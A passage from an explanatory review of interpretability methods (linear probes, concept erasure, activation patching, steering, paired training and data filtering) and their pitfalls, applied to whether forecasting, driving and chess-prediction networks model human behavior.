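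In another of their experiments, the network could not see its partner, which makes the setup closer to the air-quality case. It observed only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding, and it received the reward for soup. It still delivered an average of 9.4 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for a network trained with one partner and 1.1 for a network without memory. This suggests that a network can adapt to someone's competence from the results of their actions, much as an air-quality network might infer traffic from pollution. However, soup counts measure the network's output and do not show how it represented its partner.

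### Motion forecasts for driving

Traffic-forecasting networks resemble scenario-conditioned predictors more closely than game-playing agents do. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) trained linear probes on three such transformers to read a road user's speed, acceleration, direction and type, such as pedestrian or vehicle. For one network, the probe identified the correct speed category 94.5 percent of the time on Waymo's recordings and 75.3 percent on another driving dataset.

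These results reveal little about whether the networks model human behavior, because all four properties are observable facts about a road user. The networks receive past speed and acceleration as inputs, so the probes may show only that the first stages of processing preserve this information. Showing that a network represents a latent human state would require probing for something like caution or the intention to turn, with labels from a source other than the motion itself.

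Taş and Wagner also changed the forecasts by adding directions to the activations, as Karvonen did with skill. Adding a speed direction changed the predicted speeds almost in proportion to the amount added. When they halved the speeds the network had to predict, adding this direction reduced the average position error of its best forecast from 3.27 to 1.17.

But these directions were not independent. The speed direction was about 11 degrees from the direction from pedestrians to vehicles, and the acceleration direction was within 7 degrees of it. Taş and Wagner expected this, because vehicles move faster than pedestrians. A direction for "cautious driver" could overlap with one for "slow car" in the same way, and a probe that used it might detect speed rather than caution. Researchers could check this by comparing cautious and careless drivers moving at the same speed. Others have since probed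 driving policies and Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves.

### Information the network does not need

Even when a probe passes every comparison, the network may not use the information the probe found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also made a version of the training data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe identified tense with 82.8 percent accuracy in one network trained on this version, and with 82.9 percent accuracy in a network trained on the ordinary data. Guessing would have scored 50 percent.

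Much of this information came from word representations that an earlier network had learned for another purpose. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, but it still did not depend on whether tense had varied in training. An air-quality network built on a general-purpose model could likewise inherit information about people that is unrelated to pollution.

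In an artificial task, they made sure the information was useless for the answer. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe could still detect, with accuracy far above chance, whether a string contained a "c". Smaller networks solved the task just as well but retained less information about the "c". Researchers might therefore learn more by probing the smallest air-quality network that still forecasts well, because it has less room for information it does not need.

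Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found the same effect with personal information. They trained a network to classify faces as male or female. A probe could identify race from its final layer with 62 percent accuracy, compared with 43 percent for always guessing the most common race, even though race and gender were almost unrelated in the data. A probe on another network, which predicted Yelp review scores, identified the correct author out of 137 for 33 percent of reviews, compared with 16 percent for guessing.

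Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. They trained gender classifiers on faces of only one race, and probes on these networks still identified race with about 61 percent accuracy. They conclude that the networks had learned to recognize races missing from their training data. A more cautious interpretation is that the networks had learned general facial features and the probe learned to recognize race from these, since it was trained on labeled faces of several races.

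This distinction affects what a probe can show about a network trained without people. For example, a user may give a climate emulator an emissions path that contains a dip caused by a recession. A probe trained on labeled recessions could find that dip in the emulator's activations. This would not show that the emulator had learned anything about economies, because the dip came from the input and the probe learned to link it to recessions from the labels.

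A network may also not use information that seems useful for its task. In a small experiment in the blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a probe identified with 75.5 percent accuracy which of three corridors an agent's partner intended to take. Adding the probe's direction to the agent's memory slightly changed its next action but not its longer-term behavior. Either the agent did not rely on this information, or it used a different direction from the probe's.

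### Information a probe misses

Ravichander and colleagues argue that a negative result can mean more than a positive one, but that depends on whether the probe could have found the information if it was there. Karvonen recounts a case in which linear probes missed it. Researchers had trained a network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, and linear probes failed to read from it which squares held black pieces and which held white ones, though nonlinear probes succeeded. Others then found that linear probes also worked if the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

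The original labels failed because a black piece is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To recover the color, a probe has to combine "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do. Karvonen avoided this problem in chess by training separate board probes for white's moves and black's moves.

An air-quality network could have a similar code. Pollution at a station depends on the traffic upwind of it, so the network might represent whether traffic is heavier upwind or downwind. A linear probe trained to detect whether traffic is heavier to the east or to the west could then fail completely, even though the network tracks traffic accurately, because the side that is upwind changes with the wind. Separate probes for east and west winds would find the information.

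Training a small nonlinear probe is another check that takes little compute. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear probes with probes that had one hidden layer. On one network, the nonlinear probe raised accuracy from 80.4 to 85.2 percent. On other networks, where the linear probe had done poorly, the nonlinear one generally did slightly worse, which suggests that the linear probe's limits did not cause the poor results. Any nonlinear probe also needs a control task, because its extra capacity lets it memorize more.

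Information can also be hard to find because it is spread out. A probe that reads only a transformer's activations for the latest hour would miss any evidence about traffic that remains in the activations for earlier hours. Probes can fail when conditions change, too. A probe trained on ordinary mornings may rely on the usual relationship between traffic and weather, and may stop working when a lockdown breaks that relationship.

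Song and Shmatikov showed that information can survive deliberate attempts to remove it. They trained a network to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones while penalizing it for revealing the exact type of scene. A probe then identified the type 12.6 percent of the time, down from 31 percent without the penalty. Accuracy rose to 19.7 percent after they trained another step to convert the activations into a more readable form, so the first probe had underestimated what the activations contained.

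Failures are hardest to detect when the network uses categories that nobody thought to label. For example, researchers might label car trips as commuting, shopping or leisure, while the network might distinguish many short trips from a few long ones, because cars pollute more before their engines warm up. Probes for trip purpose could then do poorly even if the network had a detailed estimate of how people were using their cars.

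Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid this problem because they need no labels. They are networks that learn to express each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate each feature and try to work out what it represents. If the features matched the categories used by the network being studied, they should also help build better probes.

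Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes based on sparse autoencoders improve on ordinary probes, using language models and 113 datasets. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary probing methods, then chose again with the sparse autoencoder probes included. The new probes were chosen for 14 datasets, but average performance on test data fell slightly. They did not help when examples were scarce, labels were unreliable or one class was much rarer than the other. When the test text differed from the training text, for example because it was in another language, they often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

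Kantamneni and colleagues caution that sparse autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks. Their experiments measured how well features predict categories that people had already labeled, not how well they reveal new ones. An autoencoder for an air-quality network might produce a feature that is active on mornings with many short trips, but researchers could recognize what those mornings had in common only if they had records of how people traveled.

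## Ablation and editing: testing whether the network uses the information

A probe can find an estimate of traffic in the network's activations even if the forecasts never use it. To test whether they do, researchers remove the estimate or replace it with a different one, then let the rest of the network run as usual. If the forecasts rely on a model of human behavior, they should get worse where the outcome depends on people's decisions that the inputs don't fix, and stay about as good elsewhere.

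### Which forecasts should fail

The invented example with five roadside sensors lets us calculate how much worse the forecasts should get. In that example, heavy traffic raises the probability of a pollution breach from 0.1 to 0.6, and wind halves both figures. Suppose an edit replaces the network's estimate for a particular day with the usual probability of heavy traffic on that kind of day, and damages nothing else. On days with the charge, log loss should rise as follows:

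| Kind of day | Rise in log loss |
|---|---|
| Calm working day | 0.15 bits |
| Windy working day | 0.06 bits |
| Calm holiday | 0.03 bits |

The differences between these rows matter more than any single figure, because if the edit worsened holiday forecasts as much as working-day ones, it would probably have damaged something else, such as the network's information about the wind.

Different edits would test for other grades of human model. Erasing the day of the week should remove the Sunday dip, which would confirm only that the network uses an aggregate regularity. If the network contains an agent model, erasing its estimate of travel time on the highway should ruin its forecasts for untried combinations of tolls and roadworks.

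### Erasing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this kind of test on BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. For traffic, their method would work like this:

1. Train a linear probe to tell heavy mornings from light ones.
2. Remove the part of each activation vector $h$ that lies along the probe's weights $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

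3. Train a new probe on the edited activations, remove its direction too, and continue until no probe does better than always guessing the more common label.

After the second step, $w \cdot h' = 0$, so the old probe gives every morning the same score. Repeating the steps is necessary because other directions may carry some of the same information.

Elazar and colleagues removed several grammatical properties from the activations that BERT uses to choose a word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT identified the right word 94 percent of the time when the word was visible in its input.

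| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterward | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Kind of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
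| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing grammatical relations did the most damage, but this is weak evidence that BERT uses them. The removal took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and almost any removal of that size ruins the network, as the random control showed. The evidence for parts of speech is much better, because removing them did far more damage than the random removals did. A probe could find where phrases start with accuracy well above the 59 percent expected from guessing, yet removing this information did no harm. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

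But the phrase result depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as BERT's training does, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, slightly more than the random control did. BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it guesses a word from its context. An air-quality network might similarly use its traffic estimate only when the charge differs from the usual level, so researchers should repeat the ablation at several charges.

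Removing hundreds of directions also makes it hard to know what other information was removed. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) showed how to make the smallest edit that prevents every linear probe from detecting a label. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, on log loss and similar measures, if and only if the average activations are the same for every label. For a yes-or-no label, the edit therefore only needs to make two averages equal.

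Let $\mu$ be the average of all activations, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, and $d$ the average on heavy mornings minus the average on light ones. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, their formula becomes

$$r(h) = h - \frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\, d$$

The fraction is a score for how much a morning resembles a heavy one. Its average is exactly 1 higher on heavy mornings than on light ones, so subtracting the score times $d$ makes the average activations on heavy and light mornings equal. The inverse covariance matrix adjusts for activations that vary widely or vary together, which keeps the edit small.

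When Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from BERT, the older method took out 360 dimensions and theirs took out 17. Removal had its largest effect at the sixth layer with the older method and at the eleventh with theirs. A researcher who used only the older method to find a human model could therefore look in the wrong layers.

### Damage to neighboring information

Even the smallest edit can remove information about something other than its target. Suppose mornings with heavy and light traffic are equally common, heavy ones are two degrees colder on average because more people drive in the cold, and the activations encode temperature linearly. An edit that makes the average activations equal must also make the average encoded temperatures equal, so it raises the encoded temperature by a degree on heavy mornings and lowers it by a degree on light ones. If temperature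 affects pollution, the forecasts could get worse even though the network never used its traffic estimate.

Elazar and colleagues tested whether removing a label from BERT had also destroyed other information by giving the label back and retraining the network's last step. Restoring the 12 parts of speech raised accuracy to 97.3 percent, so the missing labels were enough to explain the loss. With the grammatical relations restored, accuracy reached only 73.8 percent, so the removal had destroyed something else. The retrained network had also gained extra parameters and clean labels, so a full recovery does not prove that only the label was removed.

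Researchers could also protect the neighboring information directly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, which prevents linear probes from detecting one property while preserving the activations' covariance with the label the network is meant to predict. This would be risky for a network that predicts air quality, because traffic causes part of the covariance between the activations and pollution, and preserving all of it could hide the loss that researchers want to measure. Preserving the covariance with temperature would be safer.

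### Patching and steering

Instead of removing an estimate, researchers can replace it with one from another input. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 that encodes traffic, copying the traffic estimate from morning $B$ into morning $A$ gives

$$\hat h_A = h_A + \bigl(u \cdot (h_B - h_A)\bigr)\, u$$

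This can separate an estimate of traffic from the forecast itself, which a probe may confuse because the two rise together. On a windy morning when two of the five sensors read high, the probability of heavy traffic is about 0.10 and the breach forecast is 0.075. On a calm morning with four high readings, they are 0.96 and 0.58. Researchers copy the value along $u$ from the calm morning into the windy one. If $u$ encodes traffic, the windy morning's forecast should rise to 0.29, because the wind still disperses the extra exhaust. If $u$ encodes the forecast, it should rise to 0.58.

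Steering, which Karvonen used to change a chess network's estimate of skill, adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations. It needs no second input, but it gives a less precise prediction because the researchers choose the multiple. Steering can also delete a property, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deletion by steering does the same thing as LEACE when the activations average zero, have equal variance in every direction and are uncorrelated. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, so deletion by steering will usually change them more than necessary.

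### Editing predictions about other cars

The most relevant editing experiment so far is in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied three networks using Waymo's recordings of traffic. One learned to drive by imitating recorded drivers (behavior cloning), and another by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). The third was SMART, the traffic predictor that *INTERACT* uses to compare a self-driving car's plans.

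Jeon and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later. They divided the surroundings into 64 squares, each 12.5 meters wide, and scored the probes by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. On the behavior-cloning network, the probes for other vehicles scored below 0.10, although they beat a probe on the raw inputs. The score averages over squares and gives rarely occupied ones as much weight as common ones, so it is strict, but probes for the car's own future position still scored above 0.50 on the same network.

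The improvement over raw inputs was larger for vehicles going straight than for turning ones, whose future depends more on what the driver intends. The improvement also shrank as the behavior-cloning probes predicted further ahead. For the reinforcement-learning network trained on the most scenes, it disappeared at four seconds. SMART kept its advantage over the whole period. This is reassuring for using SMART-like networks to test plans, since a plan often depends on what other drivers do several seconds later.

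Next, Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles from 10,000 scenes and let the behavior-cloning and reinforcement-learning networks drive. Both networks left the road more often and made worse progress toward their goals, even though an empty road should be easier. More training data reduced the problem. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the networks partly depended on other vehicles in a spurious way, probably because the recordings contain few cars driving alone. Perhaps the other cars helped show where the road went. Information about people can therefore improve a network's output even when the network doesn't use it to predict their choices.

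They also examined the probe outputs before collisions. The signal for the square containing the other vehicle was weak and diffuse two to four seconds before impact and became strong only in the last second (ten steps). Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks detected the danger too late. However, they selected episodes that ended in a collision, which excludes cases where a network detected the danger early and braked in time. A comparison with near misses would show whether early detection is as rare as these cases suggest.

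In the editing experiment, they changed the network's internal prediction about another vehicle $o$. If $g_o$ is that vehicle's activation vector in an early layer, the edit is

$$g_o' = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} w_l^s$$

Here $w_l^s$ is the weight vector of a probe for the vehicle being in square $l$ at future time $s$, $S$ is the set of future times, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A second probe then read the car's own planned path from a later layer. In "adaptiveness" cases, the edit placed the other vehicle in the car's way, or otherwise gave it a reason to change its plan. In "recovery" cases, the edit corrected a wrong prediction. The table shows how often the plan changed as it should:

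| Network | Adaptiveness | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The totals are all a little over 60 percent, but the samples are small. For behavior cloning, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 72 percent. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of about half. The behavior-cloning network changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where the edit allowed it to. An average over such different cases depends heavily on the choice of cases.

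A larger weakness is that Jeon and colleagues show only a few examples of a control in which they moved other vehicles to random positions. In some of these the plan stayed the same, and in one it became an erratic zigzag. Without a count of how often a random edit of equal strength changes the plan, we can't tell how much of the 60 percent comes from the content of the edit. The many successful avoidance cases are still some evidence that the content matters, because a general disturbance would not usually move the planned path away from the other car.

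The researchers also used a probe to measure the outcome, reading the plan from the edited networks instead of letting them drive and counting collisions. A plan probe can respond to information that never reaches the steering. Measuring the network's output would avoid this problem. This is easy with an air-quality network, because its output is the forecast.

SMART is the most useful of the three for studying human models. It has no car of its own, so Jeon and colleagues treated one recorded vehicle as its car and the nearest neighbor as the other vehicle. The edits therefore suggest that SMART uses its prediction about one human driver when it predicts another. That prediction would be a latent human state if it reflects what the driver intends, but over one second it may reflect little more than momentum. The reinforcement-learning network trained among simulated cars driven by copies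 of itself, so what it learned about other drivers may not apply to people.

### The same information, used differently

A network can also keep information available while changing how much it uses that information. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found this in Maia-2, which predicts people's chess moves. Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as an input, much as a scenario-conditioned predictor receives a charge, so the researchers could keep the board the same and change only the rating.

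One study selected more than a million chess positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. It then trained linear probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece on a given square is under threat or whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. Average accuracy was about 96 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and it hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained at the highest rating still scored about 93 percent at the lowest. But the share of positions in which Maia-2 predicted the best move rose from 14.4 percent for ratings below 1200 to 89.4 percent for ratings from 1800 to 1999. The selection of positions exaggerates this gap, but missing information about the board does not seem to explain the rest of it.

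Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into a move. They trained a separate layer for each of the 71 board facts that had enough examples. In the lowest rating band, best-move accuracy rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. Accuracy in that band still rose to 80.0 percent when the output layer was trained only on activations from the highest rating. The activations for a weak player therefore contained nearly everything needed to choose the best move. Layers trained for one board fact usually did worse than the original layer on positions that involved another, so the retraining did not improve play in general.

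Retraining an output layer shows what can be predicted from a network's activations, but the new layer may use information that the original ignored. The researchers therefore also kept the original layer and amplified internal features associated with the relevant board fact. This raised accuracy in the lowest rating band to 42.7 percent, versus 16.3 percent with random features amplified. The original network can evidently use this information when the signal is strong enough. At low ratings, either it gives the information less weight or something else overrides it.

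These 172 facts describe the board, not the player, so the high probe scores are not evidence of a human model. Maia-2 does have a human model, because it predicts which mistakes people make at each rating, but this information lies in how the network uses the board facts. Probes for those facts would miss it, and a probe for the rating would only detect a value the network was given as input. To test the human model, researchers would have to edit the part of the attention layers where the rating takes effect and see whether the predicted mistakes change.

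An air-quality network could work similarly. Its estimate of how many people want to travel might be equally accurate at every charge, with the network giving that estimate less weight when the charge is high. A probe would then score the same at $9 and $15, but ablating the estimate would damage the forecasts more at $9.

### Backup pathways

Erasing an estimate can leave the forecasts intact even if the network normally uses that estimate. Suppose one part of an air-quality network infers traffic from roadside sensors and another infers it from the previous hour's pollution. If researchers erase only one estimate, the network may use the other instead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, cite earlier work showing that circuits can be redundant or have too many joint effects to test one by one.

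One remedy is to erase the information at every layer. Because an edit to one layer changes all the later ones, Belrose and colleagues fit an eraser to the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations into the next layer, and fit a new eraser there. When they erased part-of-speech information this way from LLaMA 7B, a language model, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the importance of parts of speech.

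Erasing at every layer still leaves information encoded nonlinearly. For example, in the network that tracks whether traffic is heavier upwind or downwind, the activations averaged over all winds could be the same whether traffic is heavier to the east or to the west. The eraser for east and west would then have no difference in averages to remove, so it would change nothing, and the forecasts would stay accurate although the network depends on the information. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can remove all nonlinear information without damaging other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

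### Edits that create unnatural states

Patching can produce combinations of activations that the network never reaches on its own, for example by combining Monday's rush-hour traffic with Christmas morning. Grant and colleagues illustrate how easily this happens with natural activations that fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal position of the point $(r, 0)$ with the vertical position of the point $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the center. They also found that three common editing methods moved the activations of real networks away from their natural range.

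Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix $W$, and the edit adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, the layer's output does not change. Others activate normally inactive pathways, so the forecast may change as the researchers expected, but through a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary forecasts. Jiao and colleagues amplified features by factors of up to 20, so this concern applies to their steering result, but less to their retrained output layers, which used unaltered activations.

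Random-direction controls only partly address the problem. They show that a disturbance of the same size does not cause the effect by itself, but a meaningful direction might still activate a silent pathway that random ones miss. As an initial remedy, Grant and colleagues penalized edited activations for diverging from natural ones in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The penalty reduced the divergence, and the edits worked just as well. For an air-quality network, researchers could also patch only between similar mornings, such as two calm Tuesdays in March with the same charge, so that the edited state is close to one the network has reached before.

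### Mappings that find anything

Some researchers test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. They might propose that an air-quality network first estimates each route's cost, then the share of drivers on each route, and then pollution. They train a mapping between the network's activations and these variables, and use it to replace a variable's value on one input with its value on another. If the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

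Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Under fairly mild assumptions, some mapping will match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. One assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activations. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the input from its activations and replace them with ones that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The mapping can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to be capable of producing each output.

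In practice, the problem extends beyond the theorem. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. A complex mapping matched the models to the proposed algorithm perfectly, although they could not do the task. Testing on new sentences of the same kind did not reveal the problem. An equally flexible search could find an agent model of commuters in an untrained air-quality network.

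Restricting the search to linear mappings helps, since for the largest model these came close to a perfect match only after training. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network and discount any match that appears there too. However, a linear search will miss nonlinear codes. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that uses a nonlinear code for a variable of this kind, but they mention small recurrent networks that do. An air-quality network may resemble those networks more closely than it resembles a large language model.

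Linear mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron's value is $-1$ if the subject of a sentence is a man and $+1$ if the subject is a woman. It has no connections to later layers, so it cannot affect the output. Another direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Call the two values $(g, n)$, and suppose the model writes "are" when $n$ is positive.

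For a singular man, the values might be $(-1, -0.5)$, and for a singular woman, $(1, -0.5)$. A search for a direction through which gender controls the verb could choose the diagonal $(1, 1)$. Copying the woman's value along this diagonal into the sentence about the man adds $(1, 1)$ and gives $(0, 0.5)$. The model now writes "are" because the edit turned a difference in the unused neuron into a change along the direction that controls the verb. This result wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb. Experiments on real language models found such false features in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition.

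The same illusion could arise with traffic if a network encoded it without using it. A search for a direction that changes the forecast could combine the unused traffic estimate with a direction that controls the forecast. Researchers can make this less likely by choosing the direction from traffic labels alone. In the gender example, the average difference between men and women lies entirely along the unused neuron, so copying that difference would leave the verb unchanged. Air quality is harder because traffic and forecast pollution rise together, so a direction chosen from traffic labels will probably contain some of the forecast too. Copying the traffic estimate from a calm morning to a windy one is then a useful check. Traffic should raise the forecast less when it is windy, and a direction that simply pushes the forecast up would not generally produce that smaller rise.

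## Restricting what a network can learn about people

Ablation is meant to remove information about people from a network that has already learned it, but backup pathways or nonlinear codes can preserve some of it. Developers could instead keep that information out of the training data. By training one network with it and another without it, they can measure how much it improves accuracy.

### Training networks in pairs

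The two networks should have the same architecture, amount of training and test inputs, and differ only in their training data. In the congestion charge example, developers could train a full-data network on a real city's records. They could train a restricted network on simulated records with realistic weather and chemistry but random traffic, so that traffic bears no relation to the charge or the calendar. They would then test both networks on days from the real city that were not used in training.

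The inputs have to match because a missing input can make forecasts worse regardless of what the network has learned, as happened with the Spanish pollution models during the lockdown.

In the invented city used earlier, heavy traffic raises the probability of a pollution breach from 0.1 to 0.6. With the charge, the full-data network forecasts 0.25 on working days and 0.125 on holidays. Suppose traffic is heavy on a random 40 percent of days in the simulated records. The restricted network then forecasts 0.30 for both kinds of day. If $p$ is the true probability and $q$ is its forecast, its extra log loss is

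$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The gap is 0.01 bits on working days and 0.12 bits on holidays. It shows that information about people helps, but not what form that information takes, because either a table with two entries or a simulation of every commuter would close the gap completely.

Equal accuracy would suggest that the forecasts did not need a human model. The full-data network might still contain one, since networks often keep information they do not need. The test might also be too small to detect a difference in accuracy. In this example, the average difference would take about 1,250 charged working days to reach twice its standard error, but only about 70 charged holidays. Researchers should therefore concentrate on days when people's decisions matter most.

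A gap can also have causes unrelated to people. If developers delete every rush hour from real records, the network sees less data overall and fewer cold, still mornings. They can check for the effect of having less data by deleting the same amount at random from the other network's records. They can also compare the networks on pollution that people barely affect, such as desert dust, to see whether the restricted one has become worse at modeling physics too.

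The closest paired experiments outside language models concern proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained networks of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. They trained some networks on all the proteins and others on only the non-viral ones. At every size, removing the viral proteins worsened predictions about them but changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.008 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits).

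The gap on viral proteins between networks trained with and without them also grew with network size. Maiwald and colleagues scored each network on how closely its ranking of mutation effects matched laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest networks, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with full data but by only 0.071 with viral proteins removed. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. The gap on viral proteins was statistically significant only for the two largest sizes. A pair of small air-quality networks might likewise perform equally well because neither is large enough to use information about people. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained each network only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes.

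### Human traces in physical records

Developers who want to train a restricted network on real measurements face a harder problem, because people leave traces even in data that look purely physical. Seismometers, which record ground vibrations, are one example. *Global quieting of high-frequency seismic noise due to COVID-19 pandemic lockdown measures* (Lecocq, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) found that high-frequency seismic noise correlates strongly with independent measurements of people's movements. It reports that this noise fell by up to 50 percent during the lockdowns and stayed low for months. The drop extended hundreds of meters underground. A network that received seismic readings could therefore estimate how many people were out, even if its developers had deleted every traffic count.

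Weekly cycles in pollution can also reveal human activity. Even with the date deleted, a network that receives two weeks of past readings can locate the last Sunday dip and predict the next one seven days later. Researchers could check for this by training a separate network to identify the day of the week from the supposedly physical data. Accuracy clearly above one in seven would show that the data still contain this information. Passing this check would rule out only weekly patterns, and the data could still reflect how drivers respond to prices.

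The most serious leak of information about people is through the outcome the network is trained to predict. The Spanish models picked up ordinary traffic from the pollution readings, and no filter on the inputs would prevent this. Developers would have to use simulated outcomes or subtract the pollution caused by people, which requires an estimate of what people did.

### Reassembling removed facts

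Networks can also infer facts that no single training example contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 on distances between five hidden cities and known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. The hidden cities appeared only under code names such as "City 50337". When asked which city a code name stood for, the model was right 56 percent of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the local food, although this training covered only distances and directions.

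Another of their tasks is closer to learning drivers' habits from many days of pollution data. The models saw individual coin flips and had to learn whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. Telling these rates apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could identify the right coin from the model's answers in 22 of 24 training runs.

Treutlein and colleagues caution that this ability was unreliable, especially when the hidden facts were complex. They thought 2024 models were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so developers should not count on later networks having the same limits.

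In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) partly replicated these results by training small additions to the weights of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. With additions to a single layer, the model could describe hidden mathematical functions and had some success with hidden cities, but it almost completely failed at both with additions to every layer. The additions often had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the activations. Wang and colleagues suggest that this vector steers the model toward a concept it already has.

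If networks can reconstruct filtered facts from concepts they already have, an air-quality network trained from scratch on simulated physics should be less able to reconstruct facts about commuters, because it has no concept of a commuter. A network built on a general-purpose language model has many such concepts, so filtering only its pollution data would give little protection.

### Filtering experiments with language models

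The best evidence on how long filtered knowledge stays out of a model comes from research on dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on either full or filtered text. Each model received 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models had as much training as the others. The stronger filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in the final stage.

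O'Brien and colleagues had to change their test of what the filtered models knew, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original four-choice questions. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also tested the models on each possible answer separately. On this separate-answer test, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about the removed subject. This is much better than earlier methods, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run would cost only about $50.

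The filtered models could still use the removed facts when the input contained them. Similarly, an air-quality network trained without data on human behavior might still infer how drivers behave from recent readings, if its training has taught it to find patterns in its inputs.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. By this reasoning, developers could probably hide how drivers responded to a particular toll by removing data from the months around its introduction. Hiding how people usually drive would be much harder, because nearly every reading from a real city reflects it.

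In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a finer filter to remove medical knowledge, hiding individual tokens (words or parts of words) and leaving the rest of each document in place. Their largest network, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a network trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to dividing the computing power by only about 30. Short passages can therefore teach a network a lot. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

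Rathi and Radford found that a linear probe could tell medical tokens from others almost as well in their filtered networks as in an unfiltered one, but probes on the filtered networks had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. They explain that the filtered networks separate familiar material from unfamiliar material. A probe on a restricted air-quality network might likewise detect lockdown days only because they look unusual, so researchers should also test whether the probe can tell different kinds of behavior apart, such as drivers detouring and drivers staying home.

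### Relearning speed

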